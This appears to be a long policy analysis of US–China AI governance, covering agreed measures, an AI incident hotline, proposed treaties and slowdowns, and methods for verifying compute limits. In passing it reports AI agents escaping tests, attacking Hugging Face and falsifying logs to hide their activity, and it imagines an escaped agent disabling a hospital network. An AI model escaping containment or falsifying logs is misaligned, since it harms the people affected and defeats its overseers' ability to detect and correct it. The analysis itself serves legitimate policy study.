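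Much of what China and the United States do fits both a generous and a suspicious reading of their motives. China gives up little by joining talks, so it might join whether it wants safety or prestige. If the United States sincerely wanted time for safety work, it would still have a reason to keep chip controls, because a larger lead would let it slow down for longer. Actions that require a country to give something up are better evidence of its motives.

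The clearest test of China's commitment to international limits would be whether it restricted DeepSeek, Moonshot and its other leading developers in a way that gave them no advantage in foreign markets. Prompt Chinese reports of accidents with the country's own models would also count as evidence, since outside testers seem to have discovered Kimi K3's escape. Wong and Fedasiuk's reading would be somewhat less convincing if the organisation in Shanghai used its staff to warn members about dangerous models, including Chinese ones, and more convincing if it mainly trained foreign officials to use Chinese systems. Another useful test would be whether Beijing kept safety talks going during a dispute over chips or Taiwan.

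For the United States, the corresponding evidence would be binding rules for American companies. If Washington tightened controls on China year after year while letting its own developers go as fast as they liked, China's charge would look increasingly accurate. Washington could also say how large a lead it needs and what China would have to do before it would ease the controls. Beijing has little reason to see the controls as a safety measure if nothing it does about safety would change them.

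## Which shared measures have been agreed or proposed

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons and, by the American account, major military operations. They had also promised each other a dialogue on AI and a channel for warnings about accidents. None of these commitments limits what OpenAI or DeepSeek may build. Researchers and campaigners have proposed measures that would set such limits, the strictest being a treaty to end the training of frontier models. Governments have more reason to ask whether a rival is complying when a measure requires them to give up more.

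### Human control of weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted a machine to launch its missiles, so both could agree without giving up anything they valued or revealing anything about their forces. But the statement didn't provide for inspections or define control. If an AI warning system reported an attack and a president had only a few minutes to respond, the president would formally make the decision but would depend almost entirely on the system.

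Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the result that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first wording would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not.

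Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Without a definition of "major", a country could let AI run a cyberattack or defend a warship on its own and still claim to have complied with the agreement.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

A dialogue requires even less of the two governments, but it can still fail. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme dangers, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

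*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, recounts that when Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a new dialogue, Bessent expected the two countries to start discussing a "protocol" within four to eight weeks. Its purpose would be to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments have reason to fear criminals and terrorists with such models. But the burden of a strict protocol would fall mostly on China, because its leading companies publish their models' weights and American ones mostly don't.

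On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes him and argues that the administration should raise pacing with Beijing anyway. At the White House later that month, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi wasn't offering to slow down Chinese companies, but Beijing's reluctance was clearly not the only obstacle to an agreement.

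The September summit produced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, whose next meeting was due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both phrases come from the White House fact sheet, which did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

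The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI, and said both sides had agreed to that term. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference hardly matters for a series of meetings, but it would matter for a binding rule. A limit on "super intelligence" would cover every chatbot if the rule used Trump's meaning, but no existing system if it used the meaning most researchers give the term.

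The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also differ. Bessent reported an agreement about military operations. According to the Xinhua report in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi's wording is broader because it would include civilian AI, but it describes an aim, not a limit the two men had agreed on.

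Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their contents or when the two countries would negotiate them. It is unclear whether the new dialogue also held its own working session. According to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would bring the talks closer to what AI companies do.

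Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but, as in May, the dispute over chips didn't stop the talks.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers, but they can't tell whether it was an accident or an American intelligence operation. A quick and credible warning from Washington could help the hospital recover and make retaliation less likely. China would want to be able to send such a warning too, so a channel for these warnings is useful to both countries, whichever is ahead in AI.

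Before a government can use a hotline, the company must notice what its agent has done and tell that government. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how late such a report could be. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover that they were probably its own until 20 July. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A hotline would not have helped that week, because OpenAI did not yet know it had an incident to report.

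An international measure that both governments support therefore depends on domestic rules that each must adopt separately. A government that refused to impose a reporting duty until its rival did would have less information to share through the channel. Karson and Koh, who work on international strategy at the think tank IAPS, nevertheless favor setting up the channel now and improving domestic reporting at the same time, because waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long.

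Officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to the other country, and experts disagree about the threshold:

- Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
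- Karson and Koh would require a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

The hospital in Shanghai would probably meet all three thresholds. The Hugging Face attack would not meet all three, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei acknowledges. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Triolo's threshold would have called for a warning, but the other two probably wouldn't have. A low threshold would give officials practice and early notice, but companies would have to let a rival government learn about many embarrassing failures. With a high threshold, the first real message might come in the middle of a disaster. Karson and Koh would address this by using the channel for routine exchanges between emergencies.

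The warning also has to reach someone who understands it, and the existing lines between Washington and Beijing are poorly suited to this. Calls on the defence ministries' telephone link require 48 hours' notice. China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh therefore suggest civilian hosts, which they think political shocks are less likely to disrupt. The State Department could work with CAISI, the American testing body, and China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration.

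Technical staff could then use the channel to contact one another without first going through political officials. But Melanie Sisson of Brookings says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders, so the channel would also need a fast way to alert them.

Protecting the information is probably the hardest part of the design. In the hospital example, American officials would want to explain how the agent got in so that Chinese engineers could stop it. But that explanation might also show China how to break into other hospitals, or reveal an ability the American company had kept secret. Karson and Koh would limit messages to factual technical information and exclude intelligence and any arguments about blame. The common warning levels proposed by Liu Chong, the Chinese security scholar, would reveal even less, but they wouldn't tell the hospital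 which systems to disconnect.

Because the channel would be voluntary, a government could say nothing about an accident, or could describe a deliberate attack as one. Karson and Koh would leave openly hostile attacks by states to other channels, but in the first hours officials may not know whether they are dealing with an accident or an attack. A government that lied would be less credible the next time it had a real accident to explain, which gives both sides some reason to be honest.

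China's record is the main reason to doubt that a hotline would work. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, notes that Beijing ignored crisis lines during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States. But he also cites a report that American officers used the defence link in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared an attack. A hotline costs so little that it is worth having even if it works only sometimes.

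Ruhl, who modeled his proposals on US–Soviet agreements of 1963 and 1971, also suggested that each country notify the other of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. Countries would have to disclose much more than they would in accident reports. Advance notice of a training run would reveal how fast a rival was moving, and in *Racing to the Precipice* such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

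### Safety in parallel

A more ambitious proposal would improve how each country tests and regulates its own models, still without a treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls it "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce the risks of its own AI for its own national security, whatever the other does. The two would also warn each other about new threats and share methods for detecting dangerous abilities. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

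Under this approach, rules do not need to be acceptable to China, because neither country waits for the other. Both could still benefit from the exchanges. American researchers have more experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Chinese officials have four years of experience registering and testing models before release.

Sharing tests is risky because knowing how to look for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would share a technique if it did much more for safety than for capability, such as one that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. The example gives negotiators a sensible way to sort topics, although nobody can measure safety that precisely. Singer similarly thinks the two countries could discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, but should not share the prompts that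 extract sensitive data or the specialised biological knowledge that makes a model more dangerous. He also wants American companies to advise on what is safe to share, with the government keeping the companies' own interests in mind.

Both men reject trading chips for safety promises. Sheehan argues that safety requires a sustained desire to solve the problem and that a half-hearted concession to another country won't work. He is surely right about research, because no inspector can make people do it well. The argument is weaker for a limit that outsiders can check, such as a cap on the size of a data centre, because a government could comply with it for purely selfish reasons.

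Contact may also correct exaggerated fears. Without information, Sheehan says, each government will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race. He doesn't expect American officials to trust Chinese assurances, but thinks detailed discussion soon shows whether the other side has worked seriously on a risk. In the worked example of a game between two states, evidence of serious work helps when the handicap G is between 1 and 7, because each state then wants to regulate if it expects the other to. But the talks could reveal that the other side has done very little, which would make restraint harder.

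Parallel safety is least useful when regulating alone would do a country more harm than the danger it removes, as a long slowdown might. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach could turn out not to be enough as the technology develops.

### Amodei's steps and levels

Amodei's plan for pacing combines measures that need no foreign consent with others that do. It has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
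2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the problem of checking compliance seriously.

Evaluators inside an American company would slow it down only a little and would not have to reveal anything to Beijing. Anthropic has begun working with them. The second step, paced development, would slow companies more, and the immediate obstacle is competition between American companies. Leicht says in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that the companies must first agree on what "paced" means. They could define it by what models can do, how much compute companies use, or how companies divide resources between new and existing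 models. He also warns that if one major developer refuses, almost as much risk remains. The same argument is made about China, but Congress could bind all the American companies.

For the third step, Amodei distinguishes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Both countries have already renounced biological weapons, and an engineered disease could kill people in either, so their governments would give up little by accepting the ban. Enforcing the ban would be harder, especially for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. A full pause, by contrast, would require both countries to give up the next generation of models, with its commercial and military uses. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", so he presumably expects cooperation to stop well short of a pause.

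He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates. Keeping them would benefit Anthropic, and Chinese critics see it as containment. The Toda Peace Institute raises a related objection to a coalition of democracies, arguing that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that advanced economies design without them.

Amodei allows the steps to overlap, which partly answers both objections. American officials could discuss biological weapons with China now, before democracies agree on common limits. He has praised the White House for establishing the incident channel, an early step of this kind.

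### A negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project proposes a much larger bargain. Its Plan A is the international slowdown that Lifland wants to negotiate after an American pause. If the talks fail and China insists on racing, Plan B is for the United States to resume development slowly while trying to slow China down too.

Pausing first would give Beijing better evidence of American intentions than another speech would, but it would also put American negotiators under time pressure. A complete stop would use up a 6.5-month lead in 6.5 months, or in 13 months if China's progress slowed by half. Beijing could prolong the talks until it caught up, so Washington would have to decide in advance when to conclude that China was stalling.

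The group also prefers caps on companies' AI research compute over rules that block unsafe models, partly because nobody can yet judge safety without contested guesses. Caps would also suit an international deal, because Chinese and American officials would find it easier to count chips than to agree on whether a model was safe.

But the United States and China would still have to agree on the size of the cap. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If both give up half their compute, the ratio remains nine to one, and China will object that the deal preserves American dominance. If both accept a limit of one unit, the United States gives up eight of its nine units and China gives up none. A limit of three units would at first restrict only the United States, and would allow China to triple its supply. No cap is neutral, which helps explain why governments find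 it easier to agree on hotlines.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

MIRI's governance team has written a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Lifland names the treaty as an alternative to Plan A.

The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and require monitoring of those above 10²². GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably used about 20 times the upper limit. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. The treaty would also prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence with less compute, since better methods would otherwise make the limits useless.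 People could keep using existing AI.

Enforcement would normally begin with sanctions and other diplomatic pressure. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack facilities where a country was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had joined. These measures are meant to address the danger that a single developer could cause a global catastrophe, but a false accusation could start a war between nuclear powers.

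A government would accept such terms only if it believed that superintelligence was likely to be disastrous whoever built it. For a government that believed this, the treaty would have some advantages over a mild agreement. It would stop the race instead of slowing it, and a small violation would gain less because the violator would start far below the frontier. MIRI's team acknowledges that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

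### Conditional rules

Most of these proposals assume that a country either acts alone or waits for an agreement. A conditional rule is a middle option. Congress could, for example, limit the compute that American companies use for AI research without waiting for China to agree, then let the limit lapse if China failed to adopt an equivalent one within six months.

If China didn't reciprocate such an offer, how much of its lead the United States lost would depend on how soon it found out. Suppose the United States halves its speed and reviews China's behaviour every three months, using evidence that is two months old. If China stops complying just after the period covered by one review, the next review will reveal it five months later. By then the United States will have lost 2.5 months of its 6.5-month lead. If the evidence were six months old, the delay would be nine months and the loss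 4.5 months.

Such a rule would need to specify:

- the Chinese action that counts as reciprocation, such as a published limit on training that inspectors can check;
- who decides whether China has complied, and how often;
- what happens after a violation, which could be a partial relaxation before the whole rule lapses;
- the date on which the rule starts.

The second item needs particular care because American companies would gain from a finding that China had cheated, and a president who disliked the rule could use weak evidence to end it. Congress could require a technical agency to explain the finding publicly, although some of the evidence would be secret.

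Making a rule conditional on China keeping it too makes sense only if the rule is too burdensome for the United States to keep alone. A threat to stop testing American models for biological weapons risks if China stopped testing its own would mainly harm Americans, so Beijing would have no reason to take it seriously. Reporting duties, tests and protection against theft are therefore better without a condition. Long waiting periods and caps on compute are better candidates for one.

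Plan B resembles a conditional rule, because the United States would pause before it knew China's answer and would resume if China raced. But even then, the United States would still go slower as far as its lead allowed. China could limit the American slowdown but not prevent it entirely. That seems better than an all-or-nothing condition if every month of extra safety work has some value.

### What the acceptability requirement selects

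The measures that governments have accepted so far address dangers that both sides fear, such as an accidental war, and reveal little about either country's technology. They also do not change which country is ahead. A hotline, for example, helps both about equally. These features make a measure easy to agree on, but they have little to do with how much danger it removes.

A country that insisted on its rival's acceptance would therefore tend to get rules about rare emergencies before rules about everyday development. It could have a channel for reporting an escaped agent years before it had a limit on building more capable agents. Negotiators would also have an incentive to make a rule vaguer until both sides could sign it, which may be why the agreement on military AI includes the word "major".

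Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. NPR reported, in a story carried by KJZZ, that Trump's November trip had led mostly to agreements to keep talking. A dialogue and a hotline are far too little for the AI Futures Project, which thinks many years of slowdown are necessary.

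McGuire and these critics could all be right, because safety may require much more than two rivals will accept. They differ more on whether the rivals could come to accept more. Lifland thinks an American pause might persuade China to negotiate seriously. Singer, in his discussion with Leicht, thinks Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects the current state of the rivalry and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. McGuire's reasoning gives less reason to expect such a change while the race remains close, though he too thinks talks could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

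The promised "joint guardrails" will give some evidence about who is right. McGuire will have underestimated what was possible if they include a test that both countries require of their own developers before release, but his estimate will look about right if they are only another statement about human control.

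## How each side could check the other's compliance

If the "joint guardrails" included a common test, each government would want proof that the other was applying it. Inspectors in the rival's data centres could supply much of that proof, but they could also learn things the rival has good reason to hide.

### Openness and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when a deal could save both of them money, because inspections reveal too much. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, so that fear alone doesn't explain why states refuse.

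In their model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state will keep a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λT − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects one that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the value of the deal, which a cheater loses if exposed. T is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the programme. Success also exposes the cheater, because everyone in the model notices a new weapon immediately.

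Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10, T is 40 and k is 2. The watcher then needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detection in each period. If T is 50, it needs 75 per cent. Suppose also that any inspection able to detect more than 60 per cent of violations would reveal so much that the watcher would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. A deal is therefore possible when T is 40 but not when T is 50. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, because the inspected state could allow enough inspection to make cheating certain to fail.

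AI may be harder than this. If advanced AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, T is very large. A government could also train a model secretly and use it only for its own purposes, so a successful violation wouldn't be visible the way a new warship would be.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. So if Beijing refused to admit inspectors to its data centres, that would be rather weak evidence of a banned project.

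How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. An AI data centre may hold model weights, training methods and customers' private data. Coe and Vaynman expect a closed state to lose more from inspections than one where the press already reports on most things, which suggests that China would lose more than the United States. But American companies have better models, so a spy among the inspectors would find more worth stealing in an American data centre.

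### Uses that look alike

The difficulty of checking compliance also depends on what an agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning them into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Making the weapon is a small, quick job that a state could do at many military bases and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. AI involves both kinds of activity. Large training runs need thousands of chips from a handful of factories, whereas research on better training methods needs much less equipment.

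Civil and military AI are also hard to tell apart. A warship can be recognised by its guns, but a data centre looks the same whether its chips are running a chatbot or software for planning air strikes. An inspector would have to examine code and data to find out which.

Uranium enrichment plants are similarly ambiguous, since they can supply reactors or bombs. But they are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so inspecting them reveals little about anything else. AI is spreading through both, so inspecting it closely could expose commercial secrets, weapons and intelligence work. American and Soviet negotiators faced both problems, ambiguous technology and revealing inspections, when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, and they failed.

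Compliance is much harder to check for rules on military AI than for most safety rules. No outsider can easily check whether China keeps a human in charge of every "major military operation". A limit on the size of training runs can apply to all models, whatever their purpose, so inspectors don't have to work out which ones are military. They still need enough access to measure the runs.

### What inspectors would have to establish

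Two surveys cover most of the proposed methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND working paper that draws on published research and 18 expert interviews and had not yet been formally peer reviewed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes from MIRI, whose governance team later drafted the treaty to stop superintelligence. The MIRI survey assumes that governments badly want an agreement to work.

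Baker and colleagues limit themselves to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. Countries would first declare their large groups of chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- the declared work happened as described;
- the declared work followed the rules;
- the declared chips did no other large jobs;
- the country has no large undeclared stock of chips.

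A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30 per cent. In the earlier game between two states with a handicap G of 10, this would raise the penalty needed to deter cheating from 3 to 10.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification, each of which could eventually cover all four points. Two are external devices that monitor the chips, one is a set of features inside the chips, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Two independent layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss only a quarter.

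### How many chips a violator would need

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations, about five times what GPT-4 probably used, and a country attempts one in secret. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish the run in about 290 days. With 1,000 chips it would take about eight years, probably too long to be useful. Inspectors can therefore miss a few hundred chips, but they must be able to find a hidden stock of roughly 10,000. Since 10,000 is 1 per cent of a million, a registry covering a million chips would have to be more than 99 per cent complete.

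The number shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same ability with a third of the compute. If that rate continued, the example would change like this:

| Years after the agreement | Operations for the same ability | Chips for a 290-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
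| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 370 |

After two years, 1,000 chips could do in about 320 days what would have taken them eight years at the start. Faster chips would shorten that time further, and so would AI systems that sped up research on algorithms. An agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold or restrict the research itself. The draft treaty restricts the research and also starts with a threshold of 16 chips, far below 10,000. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

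The shrinking number of chips needed for a given ability matters less if governments only want to watch the most advanced models, because better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, who will probably stay ahead. But if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as help with making a biological weapon, inspectors have to look for ever smaller stocks of chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They think verification could give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

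### Finding and counting the chips

The methods differ in what they prove and what they expose. The readiness estimates below come from the two surveys, so they date from 2024 and 2025.

| Method | What it observes | What it can prove | What it may reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and site inspections | Serial numbers, chip counts, exits | Declared chips are in place | Size and layout of sites | Under a year, given access |
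| Re-running parts of a training record | Code, data, saved stages of a model | Declared training took place | Code and weights, if security fails | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Power and heat sensors | Physical signs of activity | Roughly how much work chips did | How busy a site is | Accurate methods unfinished |
| Network monitoring | Data passing between chips | Chips did only the declared work | Code and data, if security fails | Strongest versions need new hardware |
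| Limits on connections | Cables and network equipment | Chips can't join a large run | Layout of equipment | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Features inside chips | Signed records of each job | Which code, data and model ran | Little, if the chip is secure | Exist, but probably too easy to break |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Any violation, without certainty | Whatever staff let slip | Ready |
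| National intelligence | Images, intercepts, human sources | Large sites, some hidden projects | Whatever an agency can collect | In use |

Counting chips is the simplest method, and it doesn't require inspectors to see any code. A country declares its data centres and lists the chips in each, and inspectors check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. Cameras and guarded exits then show whether any chips leave. If a tenth of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 44 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 1 per cent are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 460 for the same chance.

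These visits can substitute for location checks built into chips, which weren't ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote. A chip could prove roughly where it was by answering signals from servers at known locations, since a quick reply can't have come from far away. They expected this technology to take two to four years, mainly because existing chips might not protect the secret key that identifies them. Such substitutions are their main reason for optimism. Using visits instead works technically, but it creates a political problem because Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse access.

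Inspecting declared sites doesn't show whether a country has undeclared ones. Inspectors could start tracking new chips at the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Any smuggled chips would be missing from official sales figures.

Searching for secret data centres is less reliable than tracking the chips. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders might be able to detect a site with more than 50,000 AI chips, but that a state could probably hide one with 5,000. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over distant sites, so two hidden sites with 5,000 chips each might be enough for the run in the example. Inspectors would then have to monitor fairly small data centres, which would cost more and be more intrusive.

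### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found the chips, they can check how they are used. The operator declares every large job, and the inspectors check whether the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done. If they can't account for 5 per cent of the time of a million declared chips, the gap equals the full-time use of 50,000 chips, which is enough to complete the banned run in 58 days. A gap of 1 per cent is enough to complete it in 290 days.

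Power meters could help detect undeclared work, because a chip doing it draws more electricity than its declared job needs. But many jobs look alike from outside, and a government could disguise a job by running it inefficiently. No available sensor can identify a job by itself, so Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly while measuring the power it uses. Afterwards, the inspectors would watch only the meters and investigate if the pattern changed.

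To check that the declared jobs are genuine, inspectors could re-run parts of them. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The developer records its code and data and saves the model at many stages of training.
2. Inspectors choose some of the stages at random.
3. A separate data centre repeats the training between each chosen stage and the next.
4. Inspectors compare the results with the record, and only a pass or a fail leaves the building.

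If 5 per cent of the recorded stages were false, re-running 60 of them would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. In a record of 10,000 stages, that means repeating 0.6 per cent of the training. Re-running can't reveal a job that the developer never declared, so it must be combined with an audit of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might construct a passing record of training that never happened, and that researchers still need better tests for such forgeries.

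The separate data centre is the hard part, because the inspecting country needs to know that the chips there report accurately, and the inspected country needs to know that its model won't be stolen. Baker and colleagues would let the inspecting country supply and run the machines inside an inner room while the inspected country controlled everything that left the room, including radio signals. Scher and Thiergart think both sides could need years of collaboration before they trusted the hardware.

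Network monitors would record a sample of the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared job. They collect more information than a power meter, so inspectors could prove more with them, but the inspected country has more to fear from a hidden function in the device. Both governments would have to examine the design and check random samples of the finished devices. Every chip might need its own monitor, and Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. Putting one monitor on each rack would be cheaper but less precise.

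Making large training runs impossible on some of the chips best avoids the conflict between openness and security. An operator would divide these chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to anything outside it. The groups could still answer customers' questions in text, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. One group alone would need about 62 years for the run in the example. Inspectors would have to check cables and network equipment, but not code. However, the slow connections could also block legitimate services such as video, and a new training method might need less communication.

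### Checks built into the chips

A chip that kept a secure record of its own work would give inspectors the most exact evidence. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties put secret data into a program they have both approved. The chip runs the program without showing either party the other's data, then signs the result. A Chinese developer could supply a model and American officials could supply a test for dangerous knowledge, and each would learn only the score. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

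That pilot involved willing partners, whereas rivals would each have to assume that the other's intelligence agencies were attacking the system. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that engineers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. They calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, donors gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one of the main alternatives, and announced another $2–10 million in 2025 for that kind of hardware.

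The alternative is to put a small, secure processor beside each existing chip and seal both in a box that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could log the chip's work or control which other chips it can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing this device and fitting it to existing machines would take one to three years, compared with two to five years for new chips.

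A device like this could also enforce an agreement by preventing a chip from running without a valid licence. A government would then have to worry about sabotage as well as spying, since whoever issued the licences could switch off its AI industry in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also describe a system where the inspected country issues its own licences, which the other side can see but not block. Beijing and Washington would probably both insist on something like the second arrangement.

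### Staff and intelligence services

Large AI projects need many people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a banned project, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 per cent. Governments could raise the odds with rewards, anonymous reporting and regular private meetings between employees and inspectors. But they could also lower the odds by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, so nobody knows how well relying on whistleblowers would work against a determined state.

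Interviews are useful even if nobody confesses, because people hiding something may contradict one another. Inspectors could keep the questions narrow to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national inspection office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews, which might make them easier for the other side to accept.

Staff also help protect the technical methods, because someone asked to tamper with a sensor or falsify a training record can report it. But all these methods weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, since a project with fewer employees has fewer potential witnesses.

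Each country can use its own intelligence services to check on the other without the other's permission. National technical means, such as satellites and sensors, can detect a new data centre or power station but can seldom show whether a building contains AI chips. Spies and intercepted messages may reveal the building's purpose. This evidence is hard to share, because publishing it can expose the source and another country may not believe it. It could still be enough for Washington to decide whether to keep a US rule that depended on China's behaviour.

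### Which rules are easiest to check

Rules on chip numbers and very large sites are the easiest to check. Inspectors can count chips without seeing what is on them, and intelligence services can look for the biggest sites from outside. A cap on new data centres, like the gigawatt limit Continuations suggested, would be fairly easy to monitor for the same reason.

Testing duties are much easier to verify than a ban on training certain models, because an inspector only has to confirm that a particular test took place on a particular model, not that nobody anywhere has trained a forbidden one. The United States can already do part of this without China's consent, since many leading Chinese models are open-weight. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro without inspecting a data centre. Such tests show whether a released model is dangerous, but not whether its developer tested it before release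 or what the developer has kept in-house. American models are mostly closed, so Beijing would need more cooperation to do the same.

Even perfect verification that a model passed a test is of little use if the test is poor. Both surveys stress that researchers still can't measure many dangerous properties well, so two governments could prove to each other that every model had passed and still miss a serious risk.

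A limit on the size of training runs is harder to check, because inspectors need confidence in all four of Baker and colleagues' points. A partial check may be enough at first, while a banned run still needs thousands of chips.

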